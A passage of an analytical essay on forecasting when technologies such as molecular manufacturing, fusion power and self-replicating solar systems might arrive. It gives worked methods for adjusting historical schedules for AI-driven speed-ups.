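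Jones accepts that AI might solve the problem if politics caused the delay, since a small group with capable AI would need less money and fewer allies. AI could probably also help with practical difficulties by choosing better experiments and running more of them. But Jones doubts that AI will help if the concept is wrong, because faster work on a bad design only makes it fail sooner.

Jones's conceptual objection applies mainly to the later stages, because Drexler's path starts with proteins in water. The stiff machines of those later stages would work in a vacuum, where no water would jostle or slow them, although heat would still make their parts vibrate. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines would be, and recommended experiments. Drexler calls its recommendations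 favourable, but they don't settle the dispute. A sufficiently capable AI might discover that Drexler's concept was wrong and find a better one, in which case the first molecular factories might look more like cells than like his designs.

### How likely are molecular factories by 2040?

Applying Sevilla and Erdil's rule to the 45 years since 1981 gives molecular manufacturing a 24% chance of success by 2040. That is surely too high, because the rule assumes that success is a single event that could happen in any year, whereas Drexler's path requires several generations of machines, each built using the previous one.

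However, few people have worked directly on the problem, so 45 years of slow progress are weaker evidence than they look. The first steps produce little to sell, which discourages private investors, though drug companies do pay for better protein design. Researchers have also put modest effort into an alternative route, moving atoms with the fine tip of a microscope. IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but the method still handles far too few atoms to manufacture anything large.

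Unlike fusion, the technology may also be impossible in the form Drexler describes. Someone who thinks it more likely impossible than possible can't give a median date, because there is no year by which they would expect even odds of success. It is easier to estimate the parts separately:

chance by 2040 = chance that it is possible × chance that AI can do most of the research in time × chance of finishing by 2040 if both are true

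Multiplying illustrative values of 50%, 60% and 20% gives 6%. If such AI were certain to arrive, rather than 60% likely, the result would rise only to 10%. Progress without such AI would add a little to either figure. The last factor, set here at 20%, matters most to the dispute between Drexler and Jones, and current protein design provides little evidence about it.

### What does a fusion machine have to do?

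Fusion fuel has to reach roughly 100 million degrees, far too hot for any solid container. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have come apart into nuclei and electrons. A tokamak, the most developed type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber. The plasma must be dense enough, and keep its heat for long enough, for fusion to release as much energy as the heating uses. Physicists express this as a minimum value of n × τ, where n is the density and τ is the time the plasma holds its energy. A mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, needs the lowest value, by at least a factor of ten. The energy gain is

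Q = fusion power / power used to heat the plasma

A Q above 1 is a scientific milestone, but it is not enough for a power plant. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heating system wastes half the electricity it uses. Putting 100 megawatts of heat into the plasma then takes 200 megawatts of electricity. At a Q of 1, the plant generates only 80 megawatts. At a Q of 10, it generates 440, which leaves 240 megawatts to run the magnets and pumps and to supply customers.

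### Did fusion miss its dates, or its budgets?

The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the best-known American timetable, set out five options for reaching a demonstration reactor. It gave several dates, each tied to a level of funding.

| Option | Funding | When the reactor might operate |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | An arbitrary amount for basic research | Possibly never |
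| II. Moderately expanding | New projects wait until money is available | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | Ample but limited | Late 1990s (1998 in the detailed version) |
| IV. Accelerated | Money is a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
| V. Maximum effective effort | All reasonable requests met at once | Around 1990 |

The projected cost from 1978 to the first demonstration reactor was roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but the government never implemented it. Dean also reports that fusion budgets fell and that the United States built no major new tokamak after the one it had started in the 1970s.

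Later target dates also depended on funding. In 1990 an advisory committee set a target of 2025, assuming that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996. According to the physics organisation AIP, a 1995 review also found a demonstration reactor by about 2025 reasonable if the necessary funds were available.

A missed date is weaker evidence that fusion is very hard if the programme was underfunded, and a rough calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose someone in 1976 thought fusion was equally likely to be manageable or very hard. With full funding, they gave a plant by 2000 a 60% chance if fusion was manageable and a 10% chance if it was very hard. With the budgets Congress actually approved, they lowered those chances to 5% and 1%. Failure with full funding should have raised their confidence that fusion was very hard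 from 50% to 69%, but failure with the actual budgets should have raised it only to 51%.

Dean has an interest in blaming the budgets, because he chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later worked for a group that promotes fusion. The plan warned that its dates depended heavily on how optimistic its readers were about the technical work. In 1979 GAO criticised official optimism and called fusion's commercial potential unknown.

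Well-funded fusion projects have been late too. The multi-billion-dollar National Ignition Facility in California, which heats fuel with lasers, was meant to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It did not produce more fusion energy than its lasers delivered until December 2022. In 2024, the managers of ITER, a huge international tokamak in France, moved the planned start of tritium use from 2035 to 2039. So although a lack of money explains much of the American delay, it probably does not explain all of it.

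### What do magnets, simulation and AI contribute?

The biggest recent change came from a new material. In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a new company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), announced a compact tokamak called SPARC. Its magnets use a steel tape coated with a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. The tape had only recently come on the market, according to MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*, and it works in much stronger magnetic fields than older superconductors.

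For a plasma of similar stability, fusion power per cubic metre rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. MIT and CFS designed SPARC to produce a fifth of ITER's fusion power in 1/65 of the volume, or 13 times as much per cubic metre. A smaller machine is cheaper and quicker to build, so a private company can attempt it.

The tape was a missing prerequisite that AI didn't supply. In the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026), even the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, put advances in materials ahead of computing and AI when explaining the recent acceleration.

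Simulation helped engineers decide what to build. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems published five papers on ARC, the power plant it plans to build after SPARC. The company reports that simulations informed by decades of tokamak experiments predict about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, enough to supply 400 megawatts of electricity after meeting the plant's own needs (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). It also identifies where it still needs data from SPARC.

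Mumgaard (2025), the company's chief executive, divides these questions into two kinds. For some, such as how well the plasma holds its heat, physicists have an expected answer that SPARC will test. For others, such as how to carry waste heat out through the divertor, the part of the chamber that takes the exhaust, existing solutions don't scale up well to ARC or the data are missing. Faster simulation can narrow the choice of divertors, but only a working machine can supply the missing data.

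AI has made some fusion design calculations faster. Engineers need to know which parts of the chamber wall lie in "magnetic shadows", where the field protects them from the plasma's heat. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and two national laboratories have developed an AI method that finds these areas more quickly, according to Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin*.

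AI could save more calendar time in plasma control. A tokamak's magnets have to respond to the plasma thousands of times a second, and engineers traditionally design a separate controller for each aspect of its position and shape. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published a single neural network that controlled them all. It learned by trial and error in a simulator and then ran a tokamak in Lausanne, where it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI at a tokamak in San Diego to predict a damaging instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it.

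Better control could reduce the number of failed experiments and help physicists reach high performance sooner. But both demonstrations used machines that had been running for decades, so they don't show how much time AI would save on a new one.

### SPARC from 2018 to late 2026

| Date | Progress | Company's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Project announced | Net energy in seven years, so about 2025 |
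| December 2021 | Prototype magnet tested, site under construction | Net energy in 2025 |
| 2025 | About 65% complete | Switch-on in 2026, net energy in 2027 |
| January 2026 | About 70% complete | Switch-on in 2027 |
| July 2026 | About 80% complete | Construction finished in early to mid-2027 |
| October 2026 | Not yet running | Switch-on in 2027 |

The seven-year goal comes from MIT's *Fusion Energy Within Reach*, and the 2021 target from Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* (2021). The 2025 position comes from Particle.news' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million From Google, Nvidia and Others*. The last two targets come from Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* and UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million in the US for fusion energy chips*.

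The magnets were widely considered the riskiest part, but the prototype passed its test after three and a half years, only six months later than the 2018 plan allowed. Government reviewers later confirmed that magnets built for SPARC met their specification, according to Commercial Fusion's *DOE validates CFS high field magnet technology*. Construction has been slower. In April 2026 only two of the 18 main magnets were in the assembly hall, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done*. By August the company had tested 13 of the 18.

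The company's figures put SPARC at about 70% complete in January and about 80% in late July. At that pace, the remaining 20% would take about 13 more months, so SPARC would be finished around September 2027, a little later than the company expects. The figures are rounded, and the last steps may be harder or easier than the earlier ones. POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that Mumgaard declined to update the date in July.

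Still, SPARC doesn't fit the old joke about fusion. In 2018 net energy was supposedly seven years away. If it is now about one year away, the expected wait has fallen by six years in a little under nine years. At the same rate, net energy would arrive in about a year and a half.

### What happens after SPARC switches on?

In 2021 the retired fusion physicist Daniel Jassby told Physics Today that investors "are being grossly misled" about how long the project would take. Only two tokamaks had used tritium, and both had first spent ten years experimenting with ordinary hydrogen and deuterium. Jassby thought that even if SPARC halved this period, it was unlikely to use tritium before 2032. That implies SPARC would start operating in about 2027, which is now the company's target.

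The two earlier machines may be too pessimistic a guide. They were built for research, and a tokamak's interior becomes too radioactive for people to enter once it has burned much tritium, so physicists had good reason to do other experiments first. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes for the company that its design should exceed a Q of 10, which leaves a wide margin for reaching 1. Operators could run the magnets at full strength with an easily managed plasma, or use a weaker field with a hotter, higher-pressure one. This step is necessary for fusion, and it is where simulation and AI control have the best chance of saving time.

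A power plant faces further obstacles, and AI can't remove the waiting from most of them.

**Materials.** About 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion comes out as fast neutrons, which make the machine's structure radioactive and gradually damage it. If a wall has to last five years, engineers can prove that it does by exposing it for five years, or by exposing a sample to a source five times as intense for one year. AI can suggest better alloys, but somebody has to build that source before the faster test is possible. Dean describes a 1997 presidential panel which found that the American budget allowed no significant work on suitable materials, so a lack of funding has also contributed to the delay.

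**Fuel.** A plant with ARC's fusion power would burn about 62 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation. The world's civilian stock is about 25 to 30 kilograms, and half of any stock decays every 12 years. ARC therefore has to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which nobody has yet done at the scale of a power plant.

Licensing looks easier than it did. In 2023 American regulators decided to treat fusion plants more like particle accelerators than like conventional nuclear reactors. *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026, GeekWire) reports that Helion, a rival company in Washington state, has since obtained the first regulatory licences for a fusion power plant. ARC was still going through permitting in July 2026.

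The company expects ARC to supply the grid in the early 2030s. In 2018 its founders and their MIT colleagues said a plant could be running within 15 years, or by 2033, so the target has hardly changed even though SPARC is at least two years late. The original plan left about eight years between net energy and a working plant, and the current one leaves five or six at most. The company hopes to manage this by designing ARC and preparing its site before SPARC has run. If SPARC shows that the divertor needs a different design, the company will have to redo some of that work.

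### Was the obstacle design or construction?

AI helped enormously with the first obstacle to molecular manufacturing, a design problem, partly because researchers could test a new protein within weeks. The later steps could still be slow, as progress was from 1981 to 2015, because nobody has a working machine to improve.

Fusion also had a design problem, but physicists had largely solved it for a machine like SPARC before today's AI existed. They still needed a better superconductor and funding. SPARC's site was already under construction in December 2021, so construction will have taken at least five of the roughly nine years between the announcement and switch-on. Completing the design instantly in 2018 might have let construction start earlier, but it would not have made construction faster.

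AI has therefore changed early research on molecular manufacturing more than it has changed fusion research, yet fusion power is much closer. A forecaster should expect better designed proteins much sooner than before, but a molecular factory only slightly sooner. The new magnets justify an earlier date for fusion than its past record suggests, and the time SPARC takes to go from first plasma to net energy will be the first good measure of what AI adds.

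## How can a forecaster adjust a historical schedule for faster tools?

Forecasters usually have to name a date before a project like SPARC has shown how much time AI saves. They can do so by keeping the historical schedule and changing only the parts for which they have evidence:

1. Choose a reference class of similar projects. Find out how long their managers expected them to take and how long they really took.
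2. Split the expected time into stages, such as design, construction, testing and licensing.
3. Divide each stage by its own speed-up factor. Use a factor of 1 for any stage that nobody has shown to be faster.
4. Add the overruns that are usual in the class, and give a range that reflects how much its outcomes varied.

Each stage needs its own factor because evidence about AI usually concerns one kind of work. Designing a chip quickly is some evidence of how quickly engineers could design a reactor, but almost none of how quickly builders could pour its concrete. A stage can also have its own reference class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, but many companies have built large industrial sites with heavy equipment, and the construction times of those sites are a reasonable starting point for estimating the plant's.

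The best evidence for a speed-up factor is the calendar time a finished project took to complete the whole stage. Factors based on single tasks are usually too high. For instance, programmers on GitHub wrote 17 times as much code with AI but released only 1.3 times as many new versions.

### A 15-year programme

Suppose the usual plan for a new kind of power plant allows 15 years, and a forecaster has found some evidence of a speed-up in every stage except licensing.

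| Stage | Usual plan | Speed-up factor | Adjusted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 years | 5 | 1.0 years |
| Construction | 4 years | 1.5 | 2.7 years |
| Testing | 3 years | 1.2 | 2.5 years |
| Licensing | 3 years | 1 | 3.0 years |
| Total | 15 years | 1.6 | 9.2 years |

Design becomes five times faster, but the whole programme becomes only 1.6 times faster. If similar programmes took 50% longer than planned, the forecast rises to 13.8 years.

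Comparing that with the original 15 years understates the time saved, because the 15 years were also a plan. With the same 50% overrun, the programme would have taken 22.5 years with the old tools, so the new ones save almost nine years. If the 15 years were instead the average time that finished programmes took, they would already include overruns. Adding another 50% would count the overruns twice, so the forecast should stay at 9.2 years.

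Shortening the planned schedule may not shorten the overrun. The old programmes ran 7.5 years late, and if construction accidents and failed tests caused most of that delay, faster design would not remove it. If all 7.5 years remained, the new programme would take 16.7 years and be only about 1.3 times as fast as the old ones.

A single overrun figure also hides how much the past projects varied. Suppose the five programmes in the class overran by 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 150%. Applying each overrun to the 9.2-year plan gives 10, 11, 14, 17 and 23 years. The forecaster should report that whole range, and probably a wider one, because five cases are unlikely to include the worst that can happen.

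### Which assumption matters most?

The forecaster can test the estimate by changing one assumption at a time. In this table, the better case doubles a stage's speed-up factor, and the worse case assumes no speed-up. The starting estimate is 13.8 years, and all totals include the overrun.

| Assumption changed | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 13.0 years | 19.8 years |
| Construction | 11.8 years | 15.8 years |
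| Testing | 11.9 years | 14.5 years |
| Licensing | 11.5 years | 13.8 years |
| Overrun of 25% or 100% instead of 50% | 11.5 years | 18.3 years |

Making design ten times faster instead of five saves only nine months, because little design time is left to save. Halving the licensing time saves more than two years. But if design doesn't speed up at all, the programme takes six years longer. So the forecaster should check that design becomes several times faster, but needn't spend long deciding between a factor of 5 and a factor of 10. Even a factor of 5 is generous, since OpenAI's Jalapeño team roughly halved the usual chip design time. A factor of 2 here would give a schedule of 16 years.

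The order of the work can matter more than any of these factors. If regulators reviewed the plant while engineers were testing it, and both finished within three years, the forecast would fall to 10 years, compared with 12.3 years if design took no time.

Changing one assumption at a time understates the uncertainty if several of them depend on the same thing. If AI improves more slowly than expected, it will probably speed up design, construction and testing less than expected. The programme takes 22.5 years with no speed-up in any of the three, and 9.1 years with all three factors doubled.

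### Counting a speed-up twice

Recent projects in a reference class may already have used some of the tools for which the forecaster is adjusting. Suppose AI makes design five times faster than it was in 1990, but the projects in the class date from 2015 and used software that had already doubled the speed. The right factor is then

additional speed-up = new speed-up / speed-up already in the class = 5 / 2 = 2.5

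Design takes two years instead of one, and the forecast rises from 13.8 to 15.3 years.

A forecaster can easily count a tool's benefit twice when estimating chip schedules. The norm of 18 to 24 months comes from 2026, when many engineers had been using Synopsys's AI tool for years, so it already includes some of the tool's benefit. Dividing the norm by the threefold gain Synopsys reports would count that benefit again.

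A forecaster can avoid counting the same speed-up twice by recording which tools each past project used, or by measuring the new speed-up against projects from the same years as the reference class. Using only old projects also works, but they may be a poor guide to today's regulations and supply chains.

### When there is no reference class

Some proposed technologies are so unlike anything people have built that no class fits. Ajeya Cotra, for example, has argued that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from July, JS Denain and Anson Ho reply that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how hard these technologies are to build. They propose three steps:

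1. **Define the technology.** "Interstellar travel" is too vague. A better definition is a machine that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. **State what the AI can do.** The forecaster might assume, for instance, that each AI can do any job a remote worker can and needs one H100, a widely used AI chip. The number of AIs, their speed and the machines they control also matter.
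3. **Estimate the time or resources that this AI would need.** The forecaster then changes the assumptions about AI to see how much the answer changes.

Denain and Ho want this approach to supplement economy-wide models, because a forecast of economic growth doesn't predict when a particular technology will arrive. They also think the growth rates of fruit flies are weak evidence on their own for how fast machines could multiply, though other researchers have used them that way.

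Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by suggesting that a forecaster start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular factories within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The reverse doesn't follow, because smarter AIs might still succeed where the expert-level ones would fail. But people who disagree would at least know which ability they were arguing about.

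The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, the practice of working out what future engineers could make within the known laws of physics. Exploratory engineers design products to learn what will be possible rather than to manufacture them. Drexler's molecular factories are a well-known example. Denain and Ho want to add explicit assumptions about AI to such studies, and know of only one public attempt to do so.

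### How quickly could solar power reproduce itself?

That attempt is by Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he asks how fast a solar power system could grow if robots did all the work and the system used its own electricity to make more panels, cables and batteries. The answer depends mainly on the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the energy goes into more panels, then

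shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

or about seven days. Today's solar panels take about a year to pay back their energy, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. When the number of panels doubles every few weeks, nearly all of them are new, so a long life is worth little.

Binder therefore designs everything to last one year. The panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well even when very thin. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night. The table shows his results for a system that also sends its electricity 1,000 kilometres.

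| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the system | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Delays in processing materials and building factories as well | 16 days |

The final doubling time ranges from about 9 to 23 days for the four designs he considers, with and without batteries and long cables. These figures assume that the factories are next to each other. If materials took twelve days to travel between steps, the doubling time would still be at most about a month.

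The estimate depends on some technology that doesn't exist yet. Companies have not deployed this kind of perovskite cell at scale, and researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst lasts hundreds of hours, not a year. Simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on this one. Abundant robot labour is a much bigger assumption. Binder says that robots and computer chips need longer supply chains than solar panels, could limit growth more, and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

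In Binder's model, the whole economy could double in about seven months at best with today's production methods, robots instead of workers and factories running at full capacity. Free energy would shorten this only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives the main result of Binder's series as a doubling roughly every year, even with heavy regulation.

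The estimate also has no start date. Binder considers how fast the system could multiply after decades of engineering advances, not how long AI would take to make those advances. If AI needs five years to develop the panels and robots, and the system then has to grow a thousandfold, the ten doublings required would add 160 days at 16 days each. Halving the doubling time would save 80 days, whereas halving the development time would save two and a half years, so the development time that Binder leaves out matters much more for dating the technology.

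### Taking Mercury apart

Denain and Ho also cite *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of self-replicating probes. The paper tries to show that an advanced civilisation could easily send probes to every galaxy within reach, which would make it more puzzling that humans have seen no aliens. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

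The launches need an enormous amount of energy, so machines would take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Each new collector powers more mining. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors becomes useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
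- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet is suitable material.

On these assumptions, the machines finish in 31 years and remove most of the planet in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter, because exponential growth needs only a few cycles of mining and building. This is true of most of the assumptions, but the length of a cycle does matter. The 31 years cover about six cycles, so if each took ten years instead of five, the job would probably take at least two decades longer.

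The weight of the probe's self-copying part matters even more. Armstrong and Sandberg choose 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighing one gram can build a tree that makes more acorns. At that weight, and with fusion rockets to slow the probes down, the finished swarm could power all the launches in six hours. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design, and at that weight the launches would take 11,400 years. Both periods are short compared with the age of the universe, so their conclusion about aliens holds, but the range is too wide for a forecaster interested in human timescales to use.

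The study's 31 years start only once the self-running mining machines exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that humans will probably have self-replicators and AI at some point in the next few millennia, although Denain and Ho describe the study as showing that humanity could begin such a project within decades. Armstrong and Sandberg also say that showing that a machine is compatible with physics is the easy part, and that working out "when, how and if" anyone could build it is much harder.

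### Did the successful visionaries get the dates right?

Denain and Ho give two examples from spaceflight to show that exploratory engineering can work. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough to leave the Earth, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. According to ESA's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky*, he worked out that reaching orbit takes a speed of 8 kilometres a second, and that a multi-stage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could achieve it. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television around the world with three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator.

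Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples for their success. Both men were right about what was possible but less impressive at predicting when it would happen. Tsiolkovsky long regarded his work as calculations about the distant future. In 1935, after seeing the progress of younger Soviet engineers, he wrote that remarkable results would come "within a few decades", according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Tsiolkovsky and his legacy*. The first satellite flew 22 years later. His equation had not changed since 1903, so his forecast improved because he had seen the engineers' progress.

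Arthur C. Clarke first published his idea for geostationary communications satellites in a letter to Wireless World, *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), which placed them "perhaps half a century ahead". The first commercial one went up in April 1965, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*, 20 years later rather than 50.

Later in 1945, after the first atomic bombs, Clarke wrote in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945) that atomic power had brought space travel half a century nearer, and he expected atomic rockets within about twenty years. He also imagined relay stations with living quarters for a crew. Relay satellites did come much sooner than his February letter had suggested, but they were launched on chemical rockets and had no crew. Clarke was right to shorten the schedule, but atomic power contributed nothing. People could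 make the same mistake by expecting AI to speed up a technology that instead arrives early because of a new material or a rise in funding.

Other careful studies did much worse. In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist O'Neill (1974) calculated the structure, energy supply and meteoroid damage of huge rotating space colonies, using only materials that existed at the time. He gave 1988 as the earliest possible date for a colony of 10,000 people and 2008 for one that could hold up to 20 million. Nobody has built even the small one. These dates were not strictly predictions, but O'Neill also thought that building the first colony would take about as much labour per tonne as building a large bridge on Earth, when no one had any experience of building such things in space.

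### From a possible design to a date

Designs of this kind often leave out steps that nobody knows how to do yet. *Falsifiable design* (Unenumerated, 2007), by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, compares such designs with patents. A patent has to describe an invention in enough detail for another engineer to build it, and the law requires more detail in chemistry and biology, where results are harder to predict, than in mechanics or software. Futuristic designs can't meet that standard, so Szabo proposes a weaker one, under which designers would list every assumption that no laboratory has tested and describe experiments to test it.

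By this standard, Clarke's orbits were safe to predict because they rested on simple, well-tested physics. Predictions about new materials and chemical reactions are much riskier. In Binder's design, a forecaster can trust estimates of sunlight and of electrical losses in a cable more than estimates of how long a perovskite film will last. Szabo thinks that most of the uncertainty in Drexler's molecular factories comes from one chemical question, whether machines can build by positioning molecules, and that the mechanics and software are more predictable. If so, forecasters would learn far more from an experiment on that question than from a more detailed design of the factory.

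Omitted steps can affect a date more than the assumed ability of the AI. Suppose an exploratory design needs five generations of machines, each with a year of design and a year of building and testing:

- With today's tools, the work takes 10 years.
- With AI that designs ten times faster, it takes 5.5 years.
- With AI that designs a hundred times faster, it takes just over 5 years.
- If the designer overlooked three generations, even the hundred-times-faster AI needs just over 8 years.

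In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows Drexler's factories but sees no argument that they will come soon. That physics would also fit technology advancing at today's pace for centuries, or ten times more slowly for millennia. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years after Drexler's 1986 book, and that one to three centuries remained, which assumes a steady pace. A commenter replied that the guess might be right if human minds did the work, but that advanced machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

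Denain and Ho partly avoid Hanson's objection by saying that their approach mainly aims to show a plausible route, given enough resources, rather than an exact date. But their third step is to estimate how long the AI would take, and a route alone isn't enough for that. A forecaster can get closer by dividing the route into stages and looking for a reference class for each. There is no class for molecular factories, but there are records of how long chemists take to make a new enzyme work, how many versions of a new instrument fail before one succeeds, and how long companies take to build a clean room. The forecaster can then apply speed-ups and overruns to those stages, as in the 15-year programme. If a stage has no comparable case, the forecaster needs to give it a very wide range or run an experiment before the total is informative.
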